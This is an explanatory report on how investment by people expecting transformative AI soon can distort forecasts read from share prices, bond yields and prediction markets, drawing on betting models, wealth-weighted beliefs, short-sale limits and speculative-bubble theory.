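# How investment by AI optimists affects market-based forecasts of transformative AI

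## What it means to read an AI forecast from a market price

A market-based forecast is a probability or date for a future event that an analyst infers from the prices at which investors trade. Since about 2023, a small group of economists and forecasters has examined share prices, AI company valuations and bond yields for signs of whether, and how soon, AI will transform the economy. One difficulty is that much of the money behind these prices belongs to people who already expect the transformation to come soon, some of whom founded, work for or supply the companies being valued.

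"Transformative" needs a definition because the word is also used loosely in marketing. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A later note from the same grantmaker, Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, mainly emphasizes how large a change that is. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, gave the term a definition that economists can model. In their definition, AI either pushes the growth of world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual pace, or causes human extinction. This report uses the term in that sense, but treats 30% as a rough illustration and not a threshold. Growth of 5% would not count, though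 Halperin says in an interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that even 5% would be astounding.

Forecasters turn to market prices partly because the alternatives are weak. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, though the two questions sound nearly equivalent. The respondents also had nothing to lose by being wrong, whereas traders can lose money. A trader who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, which pushes the price up a little, so the price comes to combine small pieces of knowledge held by many people.

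The strong form of this idea is the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that a price already reflects all public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. In an essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish write that the current price is "almost certainly wrong", but that nobody knows in which direction. Their best example of learning from prices concerns the hydrogen bomb. After the announcement of the American tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while shares in the producers of other candidate metals stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian, then at RAND, correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium, and RAND's leadership suppressed his paper. The case is impressive, but some people already knew that the bomb used lithium, whereas nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive.

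Prediction markets, where people bet on the event itself, would give a more direct forecast. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, shows that in a broad class of models, the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens is close to traders' average belief about its probability. How close depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary. But Sarma and colleagues point out that a bet on a distant event locks up the bettor's money for years, that few people trade such contracts, and that someone with a stake in an AI company could cheaply move the price to influence the story about AI. So analysts use shares and bonds instead, which trade in enormous volume but exist for other purposes.

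### From a price to a probability

Finance theory gives a general rule for the step from price to belief. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write it as

V = E[M × Y]

where V is today's price, Y is what the asset will pay, and M is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption at that future date. E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

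Take a share that will be worth 400 if transformative AI arrives and 80 if it does not, and for the moment ignore discounting by setting M to 1. If p is the probability of transformative AI, a fair price is 400p + 80(1 − p), which rearranges to

p = (price − 80) / 320

At a price of 112, the implied probability is 32/320, or 10%. This is the probability that would make the observed price fair under the stated model.

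The forecast an analyst infers from a price depends heavily on the model used. Suppose every investor believes the 10% probability, but expects to be so rich in the transformed world that an extra dollar there is worth half as much as in the ordinary one. The weight on the transformed world then falls to (0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90), about 5.3%, and the share trades near 97. Now suppose investors expect to lose their jobs to AI, so that an extra dollar in the transformed world is worth twice as much. The weight rises to about 18%, and the share trades near 138. Investors believe the same 10% probability in both cases, but an analyst who ignored the discount factor would report 5% in the first and 18% in the second.

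Extinction is at the far end of this range. Dead investors can't use a share's payoff, so the discount factor in that outcome is zero and the outcome drops out of the sum. The 400/80 calculation therefore almost entirely misses half of the definition of transformative AI, and at best measures belief in the kind that people survive. Bond yields may capture the risk of extinction better, since people who fear it have less reason to save.

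Even for survivable transformative AI, a rise in a share price is ambiguous. Andrews and Farboodi note that it can reflect a change in either the payments investors expect or how they discount them. It is also impossible to test the price alone, because comparing it with a "correct" price also tests the model that produced the correct price. Chow and colleagues trace this difficulty to the economist Eugene Fama in 1970.

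### How the implied figure can go wrong

In the simple version, a share price of 112 implies a probability of 32/320, or 10%. If a large buyer, such as a fund that has to hold every share in an index, then lifts the price to 128, the formula gives 48/320, or 15%, even though nobody has learned anything about AI or changed their mind. The price has risen by a seventh and the implied probability by half. Small changes in price can cause large changes in the forecast because 80 of the price is there whether or not AI transforms anything, so the whole increase is added to the speculative part.

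Distortion here means the gap between the implied probability and the forecast that a well-informed observer would make. If that observer would put the chance at 10%, the distortion in the price of 128 is five percentage points. Nobody can measure the gap directly, because no such observer is available to consult, but analysts can look for the things that produce it.

Chow and colleagues describe asset prices, roughly, as reflecting a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs, so a few rich AI optimists can outweigh many less wealthy doubters.

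Some demand for shares does not reflect beliefs about AI at all, and index funds are its mildest form. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold $26 billion of shares privately alongside its stock-market listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, lists the buyers as Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Most of them make chips or rent out computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, however much computing it ends up using. A supplier may reasonably pay more for a stake in such a customer than the stake would be worth purely as a bet on AI. The price these firms accepted is therefore weak evidence of what they think will happen, though this does not show that any of them overpaid.

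The implied probability also depends on the assumed payoffs. The 400 in the example is an analyst's guess. If the share would really be worth 720 in a transformed economy, the same price of 112 implies 5%. The example also needs more than two outcomes. In a third, AI is a very good business, the economy grows at its ordinary rate, and the share is worth 200. If investors give that outcome a 20% chance, it accounts for 24 of the 32 above the floor, and with the transformative payoff at 400, the price implies only a 2.5% probability of transformative AI. If they give it just under 27%, it accounts for all 32, so a buyer who thinks transformative AI is a fantasy could still pay 112.

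One response is to read many prices together. An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues roughly that if investors expected transformative AI, AI assets and the things that complement them would be expensive, companies that AI could replace would be cheap, and interest rates would be high. This whole pattern is less likely to arise by accident than one high share price. Ordinary commercial success for AI would still produce part of it, and interest rates are the most likely to differ between that case and transformative AI.

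### Who holds AI-optimist capital

AI-optimist capital is money that people and firms who expect transformative AI soon have invested or are spending. The founders and staff of AI companies are the clearest case. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, the co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, roughly 10% of the company. At the listing price of $83 a share, those are worth about $140 billion, before subtracting any shares they sold in the offering. A founder who declines to sell at $83 also supports the price by keeping shares off the market, even though founders did not pay $83 for them.

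The company's spending also reflects their conviction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, and puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, quotes the company's description of investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

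It is harder to tell which outside investors are AI optimists. Anthropic raised $45.7 billion in its last private round, in May and June 2026. GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of the round's leaders, published a list of participants that includes venture firms such as General Catalyst and Lightspeed, as well as Fidelity, Blackstone and Capital Group, which manage ordinary people's savings. Some of these investors may expect a new industrial revolution, while others were presumably buying shares in a fast-growing software company. There is less doubt about dedicated hedge funds such as Situational Awareness, which exists to bet on rapid AI progress and can enlarge the bet with borrowed money.

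The largest sums belong to the big technology firms, where the link to belief is looser still. By Lichtenberg's figures, Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion at the listing price and Google's 13.4% about $147 billion, but the two had put in only about $51 billion in cash between them. The rest came from the rise in Anthropic's price. Sarma and colleagues give a 2025 figure of more than $300 billion a year for what Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta spend on their own data centres. The paper treats this spending as an implicit forecast by people with something to lose, but also gives reasons to discount it. A firm may spend because it fears a rival getting there first, however likely it thinks transformative AI is, and a handful of very rich companies may have few better uses for the money.

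How much of all this counts as "AI-optimist" is uncertain by a factor of several. In the Mercatus Center interview in March 2026, Halperin said that people in San Francisco were moving "tens of billions of dollars" on the belief that something like another Industrial Revolution was near. By November, the founders of a single company had more than that in paper wealth.

The public buyers are another group. Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The listing and the private sale together raised about $119.5 billion, the final figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Investors came to the sale worried about heavy spending, debt, regulation and whether AI companies can turn growth into profit, according to The Straits Times'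 *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). These are ordinary concerns about a business, and someone who expected the economy to grow by 30% a year, or to end, would probably have others. So a high price for AI shares does not by itself show that optimists dominate the market or that the market expects transformative AI.

### Whether the optimists know more

Buying that moves the price can make the forecast more accurate, though the discussion so far has treated it as a nuisance. Suppose the well-informed observer would put the chance of transformative AI at 20%. Then the price of 112, which implies 10%, is ten points too low, and a buyer who lifts it to 128 halves the error. If that buyer is an AI optimist acting on good information, the market is working as it should. The rise in Alchian's lithium shares, for example, did not depend on the average investor having a view on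 bomb design.

There is a decent case that the optimists have good information. People inside AI companies see new models before anyone else, and some of what they know seems to reach prices early. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields began to move before major models were publicly released, and they note that outside experts had early access to at least some of those models. Other forecasters have also moved towards the optimists. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. This agreement doesn't yet show that the optimists are right, and Metaculus sets a lower bar than many definitions of general AI, let alone transformative AI. Still, many careful forecasters now share the view that the optimists held in 2020.

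However, Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms investing the most often make the boldest claims about when transformative AI will arrive, so their investments and forecasts are one piece of evidence rather than two. The optimists' advantage may also be in predicting AI capabilities rather than economic effects. Someone can consistently expect very capable AI within a few years and a slow transformation of the economy, held up by regulation, robotics and the time organisations take to change. An engineer at an AI company may know months ahead what the next model can do, but have no better idea than a bond trader how fast hospitals and building firms will use it.

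## How a price weights beliefs by capital

Chow and colleagues remark that asset prices in real markets roughly reflect a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. This description is exact in a simple betting model, which shows how far a small group of AI optimists can move a price and what their influence depends on.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by a certain date and nothing if it does not. Its price is π. A trader with wealth y thinks the event has probability q. After buying x contracts, the trader will have y + x(1 − π) if the event happens and y − xπ if it doesn't. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start with traders who have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them and that ruin is infinitely bad. Such a trader picks the x that maximises

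q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ)

and the answer is

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

A trader whose belief is above the price buys, and one whose belief is below it sells. Somebody has to sell every contract that somebody else buys, so the x's of all traders add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

π = Σyq / Σy

This is the wealth-weighted belief. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, derive the same formula for gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, which sizes each bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. Following the rule is equivalent to maximizing expected logarithmic utility.

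Now put $100 in the market. Optimists hold $5 of it and believe 60%, while everyone else believes 5%. The price is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.75%

So people with a twentieth of the money raise the price by more than half, from 5% to 7.75%. If they supply half the money, the price is 32.5%.

The price weights beliefs by the money active in this market, which can be very different from total wealth. At a price of 7.75%, the doubters in the model stand to lose about $34 of their $95 if transformative AI arrives, and to gain less than $3 if it does not. They take the bet because they think the odds favour them, but a pension fund with the same opinion almost certainly would not take it.

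Beygelzimer and colleagues let each trader bet only a fraction λ of the amount the Kelly rule prescribes, so a trader's weight in the price is λ times their wealth. If the optimists bet their full Kelly amount and the doubters bet a nineteenth of theirs, the doubters' $95 counts for as much as the optimists' $5. The price then rises from 7.75% to 32.5%, although no one's beliefs or wealth have changed.

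### How much depends on the way people bet

The formula depends on the convenient assumption of logarithmic utility. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, examined traders who have a fixed budget and care only about their expected winnings. They stake the whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced, so at a price of 50%, a trader who thinks the chance is 51% has the same effect as one with the same budget who is certain. In this model, the price equals the share of the money held by traders who think the probability is higher than the price.

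This makes it hard to recover the average belief. Manski proved that a price of π implies only that the mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π². The mean is near the top of that range when a fraction π of traders are certain the event will happen and the rest put its probability just below the price. It is near the bottom when a fraction π put the probability just above the price and the rest think the event impossible. At a price of 50%, the mean could be anything from 25% to 75%. The range is narrower in absolute terms near zero, but a price of 5% is still compatible with a mean of 0.3% or nearly 10%. Manski notes that if richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the result still holds for the mean belief weighted by dollars instead of people.

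Traders can also be more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. The table applies three betting rules to the same two groups, with beliefs of 60% and 5%. The last row uses Wolfers and Zitzewitz's demand formula with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 3, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility.

| How traders bet | Price if optimists have 5% of the active money | Price if they have half |
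|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on one side (Manski) | 5% | 50% |
| Logarithmic utility | 7.75% | 32.5% |
| More cautious, coefficient of 3 | about 6.4% | about 26% |

The betting rule makes a difference of under three percentage points when optimists have little money, and 24 points when they have half of it. An analyst trying to infer investors' average belief from a price of 26% would need to know their appetite for risk as well as how the money is divided among them.

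Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that Manski's case is the worst case, because real traders dislike risk and bet more the further the price is from their own belief. In simulations where beliefs spread over ten percentage points, the price usually came within a point of the mean belief. They also compared real-money prices for American football games with about 1.4 million forecasts from an online contest, in which an average of 1,320 players per game gave probabilities for the results. The prices were close to the players' average. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls found that 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. Under every betting rule they tried, the price and the polls together implied an average belief of between 54% and 59% that Bush would win.

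That evidence is good for football and elections, where most people's beliefs cluster. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that the approximation gets worse when the price is near zero or one, when beliefs are widely spread, and especially when beliefs fall into two separate camps. Markets on transformative AI plausibly meet all three conditions, and in the example the camps are 55 points apart.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responds to an early version of Manski's paper. It points out that people use these prices because they predict events well, whether or not they equal the mean belief. This is fair, and if the optimists are better informed, a wealth-weighted price that leans towards them could beat a simple average of opinions. But the argument depends on the prices' track record rather than on arithmetic, and such a record exists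 for elections.

### How winning bets change the weights

There is a reason to hope that the weights improve with time, because traders who forecast well take money from those who forecast badly.

Suppose traders bet on whether spending on AI data centres will double within a year. Optimists with 5% of the money give this a probability of 80%, and everyone else gives it 40%, so the price is 42%. If spending does double, each trader's wealth in the model is multiplied by q/π, the trader's probability divided by the price. The optimists' share becomes 5% × 80/42, or 9.5%. Each such success doubles the ratio of the optimists' money to everyone else's, because they gave the event twice the probability. After three successes, the ratio rises from 1 to 19 to 8 to 19, and the optimists have about 30% of the money. A failure would cut the ratio to a third of its previous value, because the optimists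 gave that outcome a probability of 20% and the others gave it 60%.

A statistician who began with 5% confidence in the optimists' view and 95% in the doubters', then applied Bayes' rule to the same three events, would also arrive at 30%. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market price and the Bayesian estimate match exactly. They also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about an event with a true probability of 50%. Although no bettor learned anything, the movement of money between them kept the price close to the observed frequency of the event over 150 rounds.

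When bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the market price was more volatile. It followed the event's frequency with recent rounds weighted more heavily, so an outcome from 17 rounds earlier counted about half as much as a new one. Cautious betting is sensible for each person, but it made the price give too much weight to recent rounds.

The paper's most general result, which holds for any sequence of events, limits how far the market's total error can exceed any trader's. A forecaster's total error is the sum, over all the events, of the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The market's can be higher than a trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. For optimists who start with 5%, the limit is ln 20, or about 3. An excess of 3 is negligible over a thousand forecasts, but on a single forecast it is the difference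 between assigning 100% and assigning 5% to what happened. The theorem is therefore consistent with a market pricing transformative AI at 5% on the day before it arrives, even if optimists who started with 5% of the money were certain all along.

### When accurate traders end up with the money

Economists call this sorting of wealth market selection, and they have asked whether it also happens outside betting markets, in an economy where people save and spend. *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) found that it largely does. If investors are equally patient and can trade a claim on every possible outcome, those who predict accurately eventually hold nearly all the wealth. Investors' attitudes to risk affect prices along the way, but not who ends up with the wealth.

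Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) showed in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* that, with a full set of markets, a trader's long-run survival depends on both accuracy and patience, so a patient trader can outlast a slightly more accurate one. For example, suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening each year and a trader always believes the chance is 55%. By their measure, the trader loses about half a percent of wealth a year relative to a perfectly accurate rival. Discounting the future by one percentage point a year less than the rival would more than make up for this loss.

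Blume and Easley show that the result can fail without a full set of markets. Mistaken traders can then drive out accurate ones, for instance because someone who overrates an asset's return saves more and so accumulates more wealth. Their positive result also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, which fits poorly with a forecast of 30% growth.

Investors who correctly expect transformative AI soon could lose influence over prices by spending down their capital. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues' original essay (EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis), argues that a savvy investor with this expectation will spend more now, because money will be worth little to someone who is about to be dead or extremely rich. The founders of AI companies are a conspicuous exception, because they keep most of their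 wealth in their companies.

A trader's capital also depends on how they size their bets. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that a Kelly bettor can accumulate the money even when a rival who sizes bets badly has a better forecasting record. An optimist who is right about AI but stakes too much on each bet can go broke before the last one.

### What the AI boom has tested

The AI boom has moved money towards people who were optimistic about AI. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, passed a market value of $4 trillion in 2025, according to The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025). Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $96 billion, up 106% in a year. Investors who bet on growth of this size in 2022 deserved their gains.

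It is less clear that the boom amounts to many separate tests. Suppose the three successes that took the optimists from 5% to 30% were three consecutive years of strong demand for AI chips. If all three had the same cause, such as a lasting improvement in what language models can do, an outside observer might count them as little more than one success and move only from 5% to about 9.5%. But the traders would still have paid out three times, because they bet each year as if the years were independent.

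The optimists' new wealth then gives them more influence over prices on questions that the boom has not settled. In the earlier example of a contract on transformative AI, optimists put the probability at 60% and the other traders put it at 5%. Once optimists hold 30% of the money instead of 5%, the price rises from 7.75% to about 21%, though nobody has changed their mind. Whether the new price is a better forecast depends on whether people who are good at forecasting chip demand are also good at forecasting a new industrial revolution. If the two skills are unrelated, the whole rise is distortion.

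There is probably some connection, because most optimists expected very large investment in computing to help bring about transformative AI, while many doubters thought such investment far-fetched. But investors who expected AI to be only a very good business bought the same shares and made the same profits, so the boom has increased their weight in the price as well as the optimists'.

The gains also differ from those in the model, where an event resolves and the losers pay the winners in cash. Much of what AI optimists have gained is the higher price of shares they still own, and they helped raise that price by buying shares and refusing to sell them. So part of the gain that appears to reward their accuracy comes from their own enthusiasm. The gain also gives them less influence than it seems to. If optimists own a tenth of all AI shares and the shares double in price, they still own a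 tenth, so their weight grows only relative to people who own other things.

Transformative AI may arrive too late for much capital to shift toward the traders who predicted it correctly. In the discussion under *AGI and the EMH*, the original 2023 essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, one commenter suggested that informed investors might get only one or two rounds of profit before the world changed beyond recognition. Shifting capital toward better forecasters takes many rounds. Another commenter, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that a trader who foresees human extinction never gets paid at all, because there is no later moment at which everyone agrees that the trader was right. Several people replied that AI would probably cause visible upheaval first, such as faster growth or serious accidents, and that traders could profit from that. This seems right if the transition is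 gradual, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's argument if the transition is sudden.

### The $1 trillion argument

The same discussion contains the most direct argument about whether optimists have enough money to set the price of AI shares. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, began the argument by observing that most people, including most hedge fund managers, bankers and billionaires, did not expect general AI within 30 years. Shah wrote that anyone who already knew this should learn nothing more from seeing it reflected in market prices.

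Halperin objected strongly that "market prices are not a democracy," because the best-informed traders have the most to gain from trading, and so they determine the price. The lithium shares of 1954 were the standard example. The essay added that some believers already had capital. The asset manager Cathie Wood expected general AI within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the expectation of superintelligence by 2047.

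Another participant imagined investors with $1 trillion who expected general AI soon and tried to buy up chipmakers, cloud providers and AI companies. At prevailing prices they could buy only a small fraction of those industries, and a larger pool of investors who did not share their belief would gladly sell to them at much higher prices. The participant doubted that such believers had even $1 trillion, and cited bets on whether Donald Trump would overturn the 2020 election result as a precedent. Informed bettors made good money, but partisan money far outweighed theirs in the short run, and their winnings left them only slightly better able to correct the next mispricing.

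Halperin replied that prices can move without much trading, because a sensible investor who sees a well-informed buyer arrive will raise the asking price before selling anything. Halperin added that the market for government debt, which the essay mainly relied on, is far larger than any election market and has no caps on individual stakes. The other side pointed out that some of the mispriced election markets had no caps either. Shah asked for a concrete description of a world in which few rich people expected general AI to arrive early but prices still implied that it would. Shah argued that everyone else in that world would bet the other way and push prices back.

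Much of this disagreement is about λ, the fraction of the Kelly bet that doubters are willing to make. A bettor who stakes a fraction λ bets like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average of their own opinion, with weight λ, and the market price, with weight 1 − λ. A low λ can therefore mean that the bettor defers to the market. If optimists hold 5% of the money and bet in full, the price is 7.75% when doubters also bet in full. It is 24% when doubters bet a tenth of the Kelly amount, and it approaches 60%, the optimists' belief, as the doubters' λ approaches zero. Halperin's informed minority sets the price when everyone else defers to it, whereas the $1 trillion argument assumes that everyone else has a firm opinion and acts on it.

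Deferring to the combined view of others is often wise. In a sports-forecasting contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of the participants. Deferring was also easy in 1954, because hardly anyone had a strong view on lithium compared with other metals. With AI shares, many professional investors have firm views on how many years of profit a chipmaker's share should cost, and they will sell above that level whether or not they have thought about transformative AI. The $1 trillion argument therefore looks stronger for these shares, at least where doubters are able and willing to bet against the optimists. Limits on short selling can prevent them from doing so.

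The sums have grown since 2023, but so has the price of the assets optimists would need to buy. A group that had spent $1 trillion on Nvidia shares at the 2025 valuation would have owned less than a quarter of the company. Optimists also tend to have their money in AI already, so they often have to sell one AI investment to buy another. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved general AI. On the next trading day, shares in the computing provider CoreWeave rose 15% and Nvidia's fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that traders sell Nvidia to buy CoreWeave.

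## Why pessimists and neutral investors may not correct a price

The $1 trillion argument depends on doubters selling to the optimists. A doubter who already owns AI shares can sell them, but one who owns none has to sell short, which means borrowing a share for a fee, selling it, and later buying one to give back. The short seller gains if the price falls and loses if it rises, with no limit on the loss. The lender can also usually ask for the share back at any time. Most individuals never sell short, and many pension and mutual funds have rules against it. These investors can't hold less than zero shares, so someone who thinks a share is 5% too expensive has the same effect on its price as someone who thinks it is worthless.

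### The price when pessimists can only stay away

The economist Edward Miller described the consequence in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), and a small example shows how it works. Suppose investors' valuations of a share run evenly from $50 to $150, each investor can hold one share, and nobody can sell short. If there are shares for only a fifth of the investors, the keenest fifth end up owning them. The least keen of these owners, the marginal buyer, values the share at $130. That is the price, although the average valuation is $100. If there are shares for half the investors, the price is $100, and if there are shares for four-fifths, it is $70. With s shares per investor, the price is

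150 − 100s

So a lack of short selling makes a share expensive only if the float, the supply of shares available to trade, is small relative to the number of people who might buy them. Suppose a company has issued one share for every outside investor, but its founders, staff and early backers hold four-fifths of them and will not sell. The rest trade at $130, and newspapers value the company by multiplying $130 by the total number of shares. If the insiders later sell three-tenths of all the shares, the price drops to $100 without any news about the business.

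The price also rises when investors disagree more. If valuations range from $0 to $200, the average is still $100, but the price with the small float rises from $130 to $160. AI shares could therefore rise if, after the release of a new AI model, half of investors believed a transformation was close and the other half believed the technology had stalled.

A moderate amount of short selling removes much of the effect. If a quarter of the investors who value the stock below its market price each short one share, the price falls from $130 to $114.

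The same arithmetic works for probabilities. The earlier share is worth 400 if transformative AI arrives and 80 if it doesn't. If investors' probabilities of its arrival are spread evenly from 0 to 40%, and there are only enough shares for the most optimistic fifth, the marginal buyer's probability is 32% and the price is about 182. An analyst would infer 32% from that price, although the average investor's probability is 20%. The 32% could still be the better forecast if the optimists are better informed.

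### Paying for the chance to resell

In Miller's example, the owners at least think the share is worth what they paid. Harrison and Kreps showed in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (1978) that a share's price can be higher than what any investor thinks its dividends are worth.

Their example is a share that pays either $1 or nothing each year. Contrarian investors put the chance of a dividend at 1/2 after a year without one and at 1/3 after a year with one. Trend followers put the same chances at 1/3 and 3/4. Everyone values a dollar next year at 75 cents today, nobody can sell short, and either group could afford all the shares.

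| | After a year without a dividend | After a year with a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Value to contrarians who hold forever | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Value to trend followers who hold forever | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |

After a year without a dividend, nobody thinks the dividends are worth more than $1.45, but the share costs $1.85. The buyers are the contrarians, who value the dividends least. They see an even chance that the share pays a $1 dividend next year and excited trend followers will then buy it for $2.08, and an even chance that it pays no dividend and is worth $1.85. The average of $3.08 and $1.85 is $2.46, and 75% of that is $1.85.

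QuantEcon's *Asset Pricing III*, an online lecture based on this model, treats a bubble as the part of a price that all investors, including the buyers, think the dividends do not justify. It also covers the case where neither group can afford all the shares, so whichever group is more pessimistic at the time has to hold some of them and becomes the marginal buyer. The price is then $1 in both kinds of year, less than either group thinks the dividends are worth. The same disagreement can produce a price of $1.85 or $1, depending on how much money the temporary optimists have relative to the value of the shares. AI optimists could plausibly buy all the publicly traded shares of a newly listed company, but not all of Nvidia's.

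In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003), José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong offered a reason why the disagreement keeps changing direction. In their model, two groups follow the same news, but each puts too much trust in a different part of it, so each is sometimes the more optimistic. A share's owner therefore has the option to sell it to the other group when that group becomes more optimistic. This option is valuable even if the two groups' errors cancel out on average, so a bubble doesn't require investors as a whole to be too optimistic. The model also explains why trading is so heavy during bubbles. A small tax on each trade would cut trading sharply but barely shrink the bubble, because owners would wait for a bigger disagreement before selling.

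*Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, by Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, adds the float (the number of shares in circulation) to this model. When the float is small, a modest disagreement is enough for one group to own all the shares. A larger float requires a larger disagreement for this to happen, so the option to resell is worth less. The bubble, trading volume and price volatility all shrink as the float grows. The price also drops on the end date of a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for some months after a company lists its shares.

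The possibility of resale makes a price harder to interpret as a forecast of AI than it would be under Miller's argument alone. Someone who buys at a price that implies a 15% chance of transformative AI may think the chance is only 5%, but expect next year's models to excite another investor, who will pay more. The implied probability could then be higher than even the most optimistic investor's estimate.

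### Whether buyers allow for the missing pessimists

In Miller's example, four-fifths of investors have declined to buy at the price a buyer pays, and perhaps the buyer should wonder why. *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information* (Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia, 1987) assumes that traders do consider this. It compares a market without short selling to a referendum in which people can vote yes or abstain, but cannot vote no. Anyone who knows the rules can allow for the lopsided count. In the same way, traders who know that some pessimists cannot sell will treat a lack of buying as mildly bad news and offer less.

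In their model, the upward bias disappears on average, but the price takes longer to reflect bad news that only some traders know. The last recorded price is also too high while nobody is trading. An unexpected rise in short selling is bad news about a company because it reveals more pessimism than the market had allowed for.

Whether Miller or Diamond and Verrecchia are right depends on why investors disagree. If each investor has a little private information, a sensible buyer who values an asset at $130 will lower that valuation a long way towards $100 after working out what everyone else must think. If everyone has the same facts and considers the others mistaken, the buyer has no reason to adjust. Disagreement about transformative AI looks mostly like the second case. Someone who expects a new industrial revolution by 2030 usually already knows that most fund managers don't, and has decided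 that the fund managers aren't paying attention.

If Miller is right, the shares that people disagree about most should later do badly. Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina tested this in *Differences of Opinion and the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (2002). Each month from 1983 to 2000, they sorted American shares into five groups by how widely analysts' forecasts of the company's earnings differed, relative to the average forecast. The group with the most disagreement later returned 9.48 percentage points a year less than the group with the least. The gap was largest for small companies and for shares that had recently done poorly, so it is weak evidence about the largest companies in the world after a long boom.

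The finding also depends on how one measures disagreement. Analysts' forecasts can differ simply because a company's future is uncertain. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) used a measure intended to separate disagreement from uncertainty and found that shares with more disagreement earned higher returns, the opposite of Miller's prediction.

Steven Kaplan, Tobias Moskowitz and Berk Sensoy describe an experiment in *The Effects of Stock Lending on Security Prices* (2013). In 2008 and 2009, a large fund manager offered short sellers a randomly chosen part of its hard-to-borrow shares and held back the rest. Borrowing fees fell and short sellers borrowed more, but share prices did not measurably change. This is evidence against the idea that high borrowing fees keep share prices up, though the extra shares from one manager may have been too few to have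 a measurable effect.

### The internet shares of 1998 to 2000

Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson applied Miller's argument to the internet boom in *DotCom Mania* (2003). From the start of 1998 to February 2000, the internet companies they studied returned more than 1,000%. They came to make up 6% of the value of the American stock market and 20% of its trading volume. The gains had disappeared by the end of 2000. Short sellers had been active in these shares, but paid more to borrow them than to borrow other shares. Most of the companies had listed recently, so lock-up agreements still prevented insiders from selling. Many of these agreements ended in the first half of 2000, as prices collapsed.

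The timing fits, though much else happened that spring. Ofek and Richardson had better evidence on lock-ups from an earlier study, in which they found that a share typically fell by 1% to 3% when its lock-up ended, while trading volume rose by about 40%. Investors know that date from the day a company lists, so in an efficient market the price should not predictably fall. But these drops explain little of the roughly 91% fall needed to erase a gain of 1,000%.

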